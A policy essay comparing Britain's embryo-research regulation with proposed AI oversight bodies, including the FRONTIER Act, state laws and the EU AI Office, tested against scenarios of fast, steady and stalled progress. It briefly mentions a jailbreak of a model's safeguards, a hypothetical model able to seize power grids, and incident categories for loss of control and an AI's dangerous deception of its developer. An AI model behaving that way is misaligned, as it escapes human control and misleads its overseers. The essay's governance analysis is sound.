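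The Warnock report of 1984 proposed a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on keeping an embryo in the laboratory. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the body's future head-to-tail axis, appears at about that age. Until then an embryo can split into twins. Warnock wanted a number because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). Inspectors can also check a number against a laboratory's records. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed all research on embryos.

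Parliament took six years to agree to allow research on human embryos. In 1985 members of the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped the research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body and campaigned for their work. In 1990 members voted by conscience instead of party and supported the research by 364 to 193.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began licensing in 1991. Nobody may create or keep a human embryo outside the body without its license. The HFEA can grant a research license for up to three years, but only if it agrees that the project needs human embryos and serves a purpose listed in the Act. It cannot license anyone to keep an embryo past 14 days, or past the appearance of the primitive streak if that comes first. Breaking this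 limit is punishable by up to ten years in prison. Doctors and embryo researchers cannot chair the authority, and they must make up fewer than half of its other members.

Cloning soon exposed a gap in the Act, which defined an embryo as a product of fertilization. Dolly the sheep, whose birth Scottish scientists announced in 1997, came from an egg that no sperm had fertilized. In November 2001 a court ruled that the HFEA therefore had no power over cloned human embryos. Within three weeks, Parliament banned the cloning of babies, and higher courts later restored the HFEA's power over research.

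A 2008 revision of the UK's embryo law covered embryos however scientists made them and set rules for embryos that combine human and animal material. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) had consulted the public about such embryos in 2007 through a poll, discussion groups and an open meeting. Parliament kept the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory.

The 2008 law also let ministers lift its ban on mitochondrial donation later, with Parliament's approval. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy, carry a little DNA of their own and pass from mother to child. Faulty ones can cause fatal diseases. Doctors can avoid this by moving the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, so the child has DNA from three people. The HFEA organized scientific reviews from 2011 and a public consultation in 2012. In 2015 the Commons voted 382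 to 128 to allow the treatment, with the HFEA approving each case. The HFEA gave its first approvals in 2018, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births.

The 14-day limit, which only Parliament can change, is now in dispute. For most of its history, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for more than about seven days (Greely, 2022, *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*). Several groups have since reached 12 or 13 days. In 2024 the HFEA recommended a limit of 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent advisory body, recommended 30 days. Each project that went past 14 days would have its own limit, which the HFEA would write into the license.

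### Why the arrangement lasted

Parliament's decision on the moral question protected the HFEA, because opponents of embryo research could not accuse unelected officials of inventing the limit. Scientists also knew what the law allowed. The HFEA decided whether a particular project met the law's conditions. When mitochondrial donation raised a new moral question, the HFEA supplied evidence and Parliament voted.

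Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics, gives a less flattering explanation in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. She argues that the 14-day limit on embryo research hardly restricted scientists while they could not reach it, and that they began asking for an extension once they could. This is a serious objection to treating the limit as a proven success, because it has had practical force only since about 2016, and within eight years the regulator itself wanted to double it.

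The evidence for dividing the work between Parliament and the HFEA is stronger, because licensing restricted research from the start and the system coped with cloning and mitochondrial donation. The United States is a rough comparison. A federal ethics board recommended the same 14-day limit in 1979, but Congress never enacted it or created a regulator. Since 1996 Congress has banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, while leaving privately funded work to laws that vary by state. The two countries also differ in religion and politics, so Britain's success cannot be credited entirely to its regulatory system.

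The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) also works under outdated definitions. Scientists can now build models of early embryos from stem cells, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics says this work falls outside the current rules. The council wants Parliament to regulate the models separately, because Australia's decision to treat them as embryos effectively halted the research there.

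### Where AI differs

AI has no agreed line like the 14-day limit on embryo research. Most people would probably support a ban on releasing models that can help an amateur kill thousands of people, but inspectors have no similarly simple way to check whether a model can do that. They can measure computing power, but it is a poor guide to danger. A legislature could start with lines that are easy to check, such as a ban on publishing a frontier model's weights until the oversight body has finished its tests.

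Legislators could also copy the timing of the British limit by restricting an ability before any company has it and can profit from it. Researchers took about 25 years to learn how to keep embryos alive long enough to reach that limit. Companies might reach an AI limit within months, and arguments about moving it would then start before the public had grown used to it.

National control over AI is weaker too. The HFEA can inspect every licensed laboratory in Britain, but Britons mostly use AI models from foreign companies. Britain could block a foreign service but could not recall copies of published model weights.

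The commercial stakes are also much larger in AI than in embryo research, a small field that depends heavily on public and charitable money. AI companies can spend large sums on lobbying. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, complained that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund politicians through political committees (Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026)). A legislature's vote for an AI limit gives it less legitimacy if the public believes that AI companies bought the vote.

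### What Americans want, and whom they trust

Most Americans want more control over AI. The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28 about the pace of AI development in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four percent said it was too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

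Adding a "not sure" option makes little difference to the main result. In a February survey with that option, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63 percent said AI was advancing "too quickly", 19 percent chose "about the right pace", and 16 percent were not sure.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 86 percent of respondents would make AI developers follow independent safety standards, even at the cost of slower progress, and 9 percent would not. Ninety-one percent thought it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails. Given four options for what AI companies should do, 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

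These answers show support for regulation in general, but not whether people would trust a particular regulator, because none of the questions named an agency or described who would appoint its leaders. In the survey Labow summarizes, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party would do a good job. The public may trust an industry-run body even less, since 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

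People who support regulation fear different things. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 percent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. A body that concentrated on one danger could disappoint many of its supporters. The body could measure its legitimacy every year by describing a real decision and the procedure behind it to a sample of the public, then asking whether they would accept the decision even if they disagreed with it.

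### Secrecy and tiered disclosure

An oversight body cannot publish everything it finds. If it explains how to get past a model's safeguards, attackers can use the explanation. Even a short warning can help them. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in internet cryptography without naming the algorithms, they still told hostile governments that there was something to find.

Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure, under which the body would share different parts of each finding with the public, the developer and people with security clearance. If officials had handled the June 2026 jailbreak this way, they could have used the public rating to disclose that a technique had defeated one of Fable 5's safeguards, how serious this was and when Anthropic had to fix it. Anthropic would have received the exact prompts, and only people with security clearance would have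 learned which attacks the prompts made possible.

Nguyen and colleagues would also let a small group of cleared intelligence staff tell the test designers about threats, but not write the tests. This would give the body information it needs while keeping intelligence staff from controlling it.

An oversight body needs rules for when its secret findings become public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw and then publishes the details. The deadline discourages companies from delaying repairs. A similar deadline would suit findings about a broken safeguard, but not instructions for making a virus, which would be just as dangerous after 90 days. A judge or a legislative committee with clearance should regularly check whether keeping such findings secret is still justified.

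The American government has kept even its rules secret. In August 2026 the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act to request the unpublished text of the voluntary framework, and it sued on September 1. The group argues that officials are choosing which companies may release products, and which customers may use them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later in September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

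The government then declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld:

- the seven-page framework, dated July 31
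- a draft executive order that discusses legal authority
- 28 messages, nearly all of them emails to AI companies, naming "trusted partners" who could use a model before its release

The government cited national security, business confidentiality and the privacy of presidential advice, and said it could not safely release any part of the 60 pages.

Some of this secrecy may be justified. The government says it drew the partners' names from confidential customer lists, and publishing the names could tell attackers whom to target. The case for hiding the whole framework is much weaker, because officials could black out the details of tests and still publish which models the framework covers, how long a review takes and how a company can object. The earliest message is dated June 25, one day before OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to organizations the government had vetted. Officials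 therefore seem to have been approving customers more than a month before they finished the rules.

### Published reasons, appeals and admitted errors

An oversight body that has to meet in private can still win acceptance by explaining its decisions. For *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues told volunteers about invented school decisions. People were more willing to accept a decision made behind closed doors if it was carefully justified afterwards. Opening the meeting increased acceptance further only when the participants debated in a nearly ideal way. A decision about a dangerous model has higher stakes than one about a school, but the result suggests that an AI body can keep some meetings secret if it explains its decisions well. The HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, goes further by publishing its board's papers, minutes and meeting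 recordings.

The HFEA's history also shows that an appeal can correct a regulator without destroying its authority. In 1996 the HFEA refused to let Diane Blood, a widow, use sperm that doctors had taken from her dying husband, because he had not consented in writing. The Court of Appeal agreed that British law barred her treatment in Britain, but ruled that the HFEA had not properly considered her right to treatment elsewhere in Europe. The HFEA reconsidered and let her take the sperm abroad. An AI law should let public-interest groups appeal as well as developers, because if only developers can challenge decisions, every appeal will push the body toward leniency.

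Evidence on admitting errors comes mainly from medicine. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about mistakes and offering compensation in 2001. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new legal claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for some of that time, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but admitting errors does not seem to have caused a surge in lawsuits. The UK AI Security Institute has made a start by publishing its own account of the security test that affected real organizations. An oversight body should also publish its false alarms and the dangers it missed.

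### Seats and citizens' panels

Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats on an AI body for public-interest groups and allied governments, and protect funding for studying AI's effects on rights such as privacy. Similarly, the European Medicines Agency's management board includes two representatives of patients' groups and observers from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. But those three countries apply the same European medicines law, whereas America's allies have their own AI laws. Some findings would also be too secret to share with allies. Allied members would probably have to miss those discussions, but could still help set the public standards.

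Citizens' panels can help with questions of value, such as how much delay the public would accept to reduce a danger. In Ireland, a panel was a good guide to what the public would accept on abortion. In 2017, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens heard from experts and campaigners, and 64 percent voted to allow abortion for any reason. In a referendum the next year, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban.

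Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes a British panel on the time limit for embryo research. About 100 people, broadly reflecting the population, met six times in February and March 2026, while 129 others joined discussions through community groups. The organizers did not ask participants to vote on the options. Most participants wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about how long it should be. This result is useful to Parliament because it supports keeping a fixed limit but does not settle its length.

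Smajdor objects that the public learns about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who stand to gain most from it. AI panels would have the same problem, because developers know most about their models. Panel members should therefore be able to choose some witnesses, and every witness should disclose any money from AI companies.

### When participation is slow or captured

Wider participation can slow decisions badly. Mitochondrial donation took ten years to go from the 2008 law to the first approved patients, and some patients may have lost the chance to have a healthy child while they waited. If AI time horizons kept growing at METR's latest rate, they would rise tenfold during a one-year public dialogue. An oversight body could instead keep a standing panel of several hundred randomly selected citizens, train them in advance and call some of them together within two weeks. They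 could advise on standing rules and review emergency orders after officials had issued them.

Organized interests can also capture the process. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), studied comments on 40 American regulations. Businesses sent more than half of the comments, and agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. Reserved seats carry a similar risk. Health Action International, a campaign group, reported in 2010 that about two-thirds of the patient and consumer groups working with the European Medicines Agency received money from the drug industry.

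Open consultations are especially easy to manipulate. When the Federal Communications Commission asked the public about internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for campaigns that produced 8.5 million of them, and one college student had generated another 7.7 million with software. AI can now make each fake comment different and persuasive, so an oversight body should consider the arguments in comments and ignore how many comments each side receives.

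Selecting panel members at random protects better against company influence, because a company cannot know in advance whom to approach. It can still try to influence the briefing papers, so someone outside the oversight body and the industry should write them, and critics should be able to publish corrections before the panel meets.

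## How current designs would fare under fast and slow progress

In early December 2026, the United States still had no federal statute on frontier AI, although Congress had several proposals and California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws. There is no record of how these designs, or the British and European ones, perform over decades, but their deadlines, thresholds and funding give a fair idea of what each would do if AI capabilities jumped, grew over a long period or plateaued.

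### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill went to two House committees that day. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so supporters will probably have to introduce it again.

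The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the past three years, and larger developers also have all the duties of smaller ones.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
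|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register; summarize the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

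The 72-hour limit replaced the 15 days allowed in the sponsors' June draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Verifiers would see unredacted records, including those on models a company uses only internally. If a verifier decided that a model's new ability had made its last favorable report wrong, it would have seven days to disclose this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce.

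The verifier would mainly assess whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. If the verifier simply multiplied the damage by its probability, the expected damage would be $10 billion and the model would pass, even though the company would collect much of the benefit and other people would bear most of the damage.

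The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if its developer has not released it. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on new findings. Federal officials could not use any other power to restrict a model because of such a risk. That would rule out much of the improvisation of June 2026, though officials could still try to justify an export ban on different grounds.

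The bill includes few provisions for the people who would do this work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must then write a long list of rules, several within 180 days. The bill authorizes no budget for this work, and its registration fees may cover only the cost of keeping the register. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a separate bill that would put CAISI into law and authorize money for it. The FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI, so Congress could create two AI offices in one department.

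The July bill would also have displaced the three state laws, which the summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names as the bill's targets. The June draft would have ended this preemption after three years, but the July bill had no end date. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, to require independent audits and to leave states free to go further. In its response to the July bill, ARI also objected that developers would still decide first whether to release a dangerous model.

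On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. The revision would create an Office of AI Security and let it order corrections. Developers would be assigned evaluators instead of choosing their own, and stronger state laws would remain in force. Until the full text appears, the July deadlines are the best guide to how quickly the new office could act.

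### Rival bills and the state laws

On the same day, three other House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline is not statutory language, so nobody can yet tell how a court would read the act.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. If Congress passed both this bill and the July version of the FRONTIER Act, they could conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would block Homeland Security from acting on an imminent catastrophic risk unless the other law expressly referred to it.

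Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less power. Evaluators would not need a license, and officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

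The state laws mostly require developers to provide information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report incidents, publish safety frameworks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of the three lets a state official hold back a model simply because it has become dangerous.

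California may go further. On November 18 the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards that it would set itself. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes that week's Californian and congressional proposals for assuming that somebody can recognize an imminent catastrophe. The July text supports this criticism because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a chance of harm, so a "present" one might mean any such chance that exists today. A court would have to decide whether "imminent" adds anything.

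### Britain and the European Union

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham indicated that a British AI bill should come after international principles, as Business Quarter reported in December in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. So for now, Britain's oversight body is still a testing institute without powers.

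The EU AI Office has the broadest powers already in force. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, test a model and obtain access to source code. If testing raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Office can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Formally these powers belong to the European Commission, which acts through the Office.

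The American bills, the EU law and Thomas's proposed self-regulatory organization (SRO) all rely on some standing relationship with the developer.

### A jump inside a company

Suppose an American company's newest model, which only its own staff use, becomes able to take over the computers that run power grids. The company sells other models and is in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The company's verifier reported three months ago and is due to report again in three months.

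A testing institute would learn of this only if the company told it. Agreements on testing before release would be little help because the company is not planning a release. If the British institute did find out, its specialists could probably confirm the ability within a few weeks and brief ministers at once. But ministers would have no AI law to use, and the model would be on computers in another country. The alarm would probably bring the institute more money and political support, though perhaps only after it had finished its tests.

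An American Office of AI Security could act much sooner, but the July rules don't require companies to report a model's new ability within 72 hours. That deadline applies only to four kinds of incident: theft of or tampering with a model's weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and dangerous deception of the developer. The office would have to learn of a new ability from the verifier or the company's next quarterly summary.

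If the verifier noticed the jump within a week and took the full 72 hours to raise the alarm, the Secretary of Commerce would know on day 10 and could suspend the model that day. If the verifier missed it, the next summary would arrive about six weeks after the jump, on average. Two weeks of testing would then delay the first order until about two months after the jump. By then, a rival might have a model with the same ability, and the Secretary would need a separate order to stop the rival.

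A provisional order also starts a tight schedule. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary cannot issue a final order until after that decision, so if both use all their time, only five days remain to issue one before the provisional order lapses at 45 days. A second provisional order would need materially different facts. An understaffed office that finished its paperwork a week late could therefore lose control of a model.

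The office would have particular trouble with a company that sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a startup valued at $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. A company like that could spend billions on a single internal model. If its revenue over three years was $50 million or less, the July bill would not require a verifier or summaries of internal use. The company would have to report incidents only after they happened.

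Under Thomas's SRO, auditors would also examine internal models, and a company's safety officer could warn the board directly. The SRO could order extra tests within days, but only its government supervisor could suspend the model, and the supervisor would have no published deadline for acting. The board would also have to keep the finding from its industry governors, because some could come from rival companies and might not have security clearances. Because its pay would be outside the civil-service scale, the SRO would be more likely than the Office of AI Security to have grid specialists already on staff.

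The EU AI Office would probably have the weakest claim to intervene. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, and this model is in use only in the United States. A developer planning to sell a model in Europe has to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. So the Office might know the model exists without knowing what it has learned to do. If the company later offered the model in Europe, the Office could investigate and restrict it, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. The Office's money and staff would be safe in the meantime, since neither depends on this case.

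### Five years of steady doubling

Suppose that AI time horizons double every few months from 2027 to the end of 2031 and nothing dramatic happens. Every oversight body would see the change, because companies would keep releasing more capable models. But in 2028 and 2029, the United States will elect a president, Britain will probably hold an election, and a new European Commission will take office. Each body would have to update its work while its political supervisors changed.

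A testing institute has no legal definitions that can go out of date, and it can replace its tests in weeks, which suits steady growth well. But as models became more valuable, companies would have more reason to limit outside access, and the institute could not compel them to grant it. It would probably have plenty of public support, but it would have to compete for staff with booming companies. It could warn the public every few months for five years without prompting any binding action.

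The Office of AI Security would get regular but infrequent reports. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would roughly triple in the six months between a verifier's reports and grow about a hundredfold in the two years between reviews of the bill's thresholds. Even at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured in 2025, they would grow 11-fold in two years.

The July bill would also allow those thresholds to move only upward. The Under Secretary must take gains in efficiency into account, but could not lower the thresholds even after finding that smaller models had become dangerous. Even if training became only three times as efficient each year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations in 2027 would need about 4 × 10^23 five years later. The office would closely monitor the largest companies while models with the dangerous abilities of 2027 spread among companies it could not monitor.

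The bill's benefit test would loosen as models improved. In the example with $1 trillion in possible damage, a model with $100 billion in benefits passes if the chance of disaster is below 10 percent. If growth raised the benefits to $500 billion, a chance of nearly 50 percent would pass, even though nobody had voted to accept that much danger. The revised bill's corrective orders would help only if the office could also write a stricter standard.

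The system would also be slow to start. Commerce would have 180 days to write rules for verifiers and would then have to license one, and the largest developers would have another year to hire it. The first assessments could therefore begin more than 18 months after the law passed. At METR's latest rate, time horizons would have grown about 32-fold by then. Yearly appropriations and the federal pay cap would add to the delay, though strong public concern should make it easier to ask for money.

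A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would probably cope best with the workload. A levy on computing power would raise more money as the industry grew, and the SRO could pay enough to keep its testers. It could draft a new testing rule in weeks, but the rule would still need the government's approval, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* a president can probably dismiss the official who gives it. Governors from the industry on the SRO's board would have five years to learn which requirements slowed their companies. Developers would support an SRO that mainly inspected their rivals, but perhaps not one that tried to slow the whole industry.

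The EU AI Office has the most flexible legal thresholds of the four, though changing one could take about six months, including time for objections. Staffing is a greater worry because many specialists have contracts limited to six years, and those who joined in 2024 and 2025 would have to leave in 2030 and 2031. Political support could also weaken if restrictions on American models became an issue in trade talks.

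### A ten-year plateau

Finally, suppose progress stalls from 2027 to 2037, and investors and legislators lose interest. Somebody would still have to monitor the models already in use and notice when progress started again.

A testing institute would be the most vulnerable design during the plateau. American agencies have been most likely to close when they were young, and the British institute would spend most of those risky years in the plateau. Ministers could merge or close it without new legislation. If it survived, its archive of old test results would make it unusually good at recognizing when progress had resumed. But it would still need companies' permission to test their models, and companies would have less reason to cooperate with an office that few politicians cared about.

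The Office of AI Security would be harder to abolish because a statute would protect it, but political neglect would harm it through its budget long before anyone tried to repeal the law. Congress could stop funding the office, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment, and the July bill's fees would keep only the register running.

The bill's spending tests would also remove duties during a slump. A developer that spends $4 billion a year on AI development has a three-year total of $12 billion and must hire a verifier. If it cuts spending to $3 billion a year, its total falls to $9 billion in the third year and the duty ends. Its models would be just as dangerous, but because the bill measures spending rather than ability, the office would lose track of them when it was least able to find them by other means.

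Verification might also become a dull business with few customers. A company that stayed in the top tier would receive at least 20 assessments over the decade, many of them of models that had barely changed. Some verifiers would close, and the bill does not say what a developer should do if none remained. It does require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number and independence of verifiers, so Congress would have some warning.

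State laws would matter most at this point. Under the July bill, states could not have replaced the duties of a federal office that had lost its funding. The November revision would leave stronger state laws in place, and a state attorney general could enforce them even if the federal government had lost interest. States might lose interest too, but some duties would still be enforced unless all three did.

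An SRO could last through the plateau if its levy had a minimum dollar amount, though companies would press for lighter rules in return. Over ten years, most of the independent governors would finish their terms, and the public would pay little attention to who replaced them. Auditors would still learn what happened inside companies, and the SRO could still order tests within days. The greater danger is that the SRO would keep its staff but gradually stop looking for anything its members didn't want it to find.

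The EU AI Office's powers would probably last longest, because ending them would require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council. The Commission could shrink the Office much more easily, by moving its staff to other work or letting contracts end. After five or six years of little hiring, the Office could still have its full legal powers but almost nobody able to test a model. If a new training method then brought back rapid progress, the Office would have to hire people before it could use its right to demand access.

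### The results side by side

In the table, "text" marks entries that follow from a statute or bill, or from the absence of one, and "inference" marks judgments about how the design would work in practice. Entries for the Office of AI Security are based on the July bill unless they mention the November revision. The SRO has no statute yet, so every entry in its row is an inference from Thomas's proposal.

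| Design | Jump inside a company | Five years of steady doubling | Ten-year plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institute without powers | Has no right to be told and cannot order a halt (text). Could warn ministers within days of hearing (inference). | Can change its tests without a new law (text). Access narrows and staff leave for industry (inference). | Ministers can close it without a new law (text). The most likely of the four to disappear (inference). |
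| Office of AI Security | Can suspend an internal model (text). First order after 10 days to two months, or much later for a company without revenue (inference). | Can raise thresholds but not lower them (text). Loses track of smaller dangerous models (inference). | Duties end when a company's spending falls far enough (text). Powers survive, but money may not; states can fill part of the gap under the revision (inference). |
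| Supervised SRO | Extra tests within days; a halt must wait for the supervisor (inference). | Best funded and best staffed; needs government approval for new rules (inference). | Survives if its levy has a floor; likely to grow closer to its members (inference). |
| EU AI Office | Research before a model goes on the market is mostly outside the Act (text). May know of the model but not of the new ability (inference). | Can raise or lower its threshold and designate models (text). Loses experienced staff around 2030 (inference). | Powers continue unless new legislation ends them (text). Too few testers to use them well (inference). |

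No design does well in every scenario. The Office of AI Security is the strongest if AI progress jumps, the SRO is the most likely to keep its staff if progress is steady, and the EU AI Office has the most durable powers if progress plateaus. These rankings depend more on choices that legislators could change, such as how the FRONTIER Act sets its thresholds, than on whether the body is public or private.

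### Features that help in every case

Continuous access to internal models helps in all three cases. In a jump, the oversight body can learn of a danger before release. During growth, staff do not have to wait for the next report, and in a plateau they can see when abilities start to rise again. Developers should have to report a dangerous ability when they find it, not only after an incident. The FRONTIER Act could add this discovery as a fifth event that starts the 72-hour clock.

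Legislators should also let an oversight body move its thresholds in both directions. If progress plateaus, a duty to inspect a dangerous model should last as long as people use the model, regardless of how much its developer now spends. The EU already has most of this flexibility, while the July bill has about half.

Assigned evaluators are useful at any speed of progress, but they would need income from a common fund, because a struggling company that paid its evaluator directly would gain influence over it during a slump. A second authority that can investigate on its own, such as a state attorney general, also helps in all three cases.

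### Features that help in one case and hurt in another

An informal testing institute can adapt quickly when AI progress is fast, but it is easy to close when progress slows. A detailed statute would make the institute harder to close but slower to adapt. Congress could get both advantages by writing the institute's existence, access and minimum budget into law, and leaving its tests and thresholds to rules that the institute can change.

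A levy without a floor and a fixed six-monthly report would each work better at some speeds of progress than at others. Verifiers could instead report whenever AI capabilities rise by a set amount, and at least once a year.

Keeping stronger state laws gives the public backup protection if AI progress plateaus, but if capabilities jump, a company might have to answer to Washington and several states in the same week. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another of the bill's sponsors, also wanted new duties on keeping models contained. Such duties would reduce the need for emergency orders, but the states and Washington could enforce each new one differently.

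Emergency powers involve the hardest tradeoff. If AI capabilities jump, the Secretary of Commerce may have to suspend a model the same day. But the July bill's power has no end date, so it would remain in force through a ten-year plateau in which few people were watching. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, although congressional committees would get a copy within three days. Courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds until a final one replaced it. A Secretary could therefore threaten to suspend an unfriendly company's model for up to 45 days even when no model was becoming more dangerous, which could put a company already short of money out of business.

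Anthropic's draft avoids this by making the government go to court first. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but even that may be too slow if an attack is under way, and officials might have to explain secret evidence to a judge who has never seen an AI case. Letting the Secretary act alone for seven days, with any extension left to a judge with security clearance, would preserve the speed needed if AI progress jumps and make the power much less useful as a threat if it plateaus.
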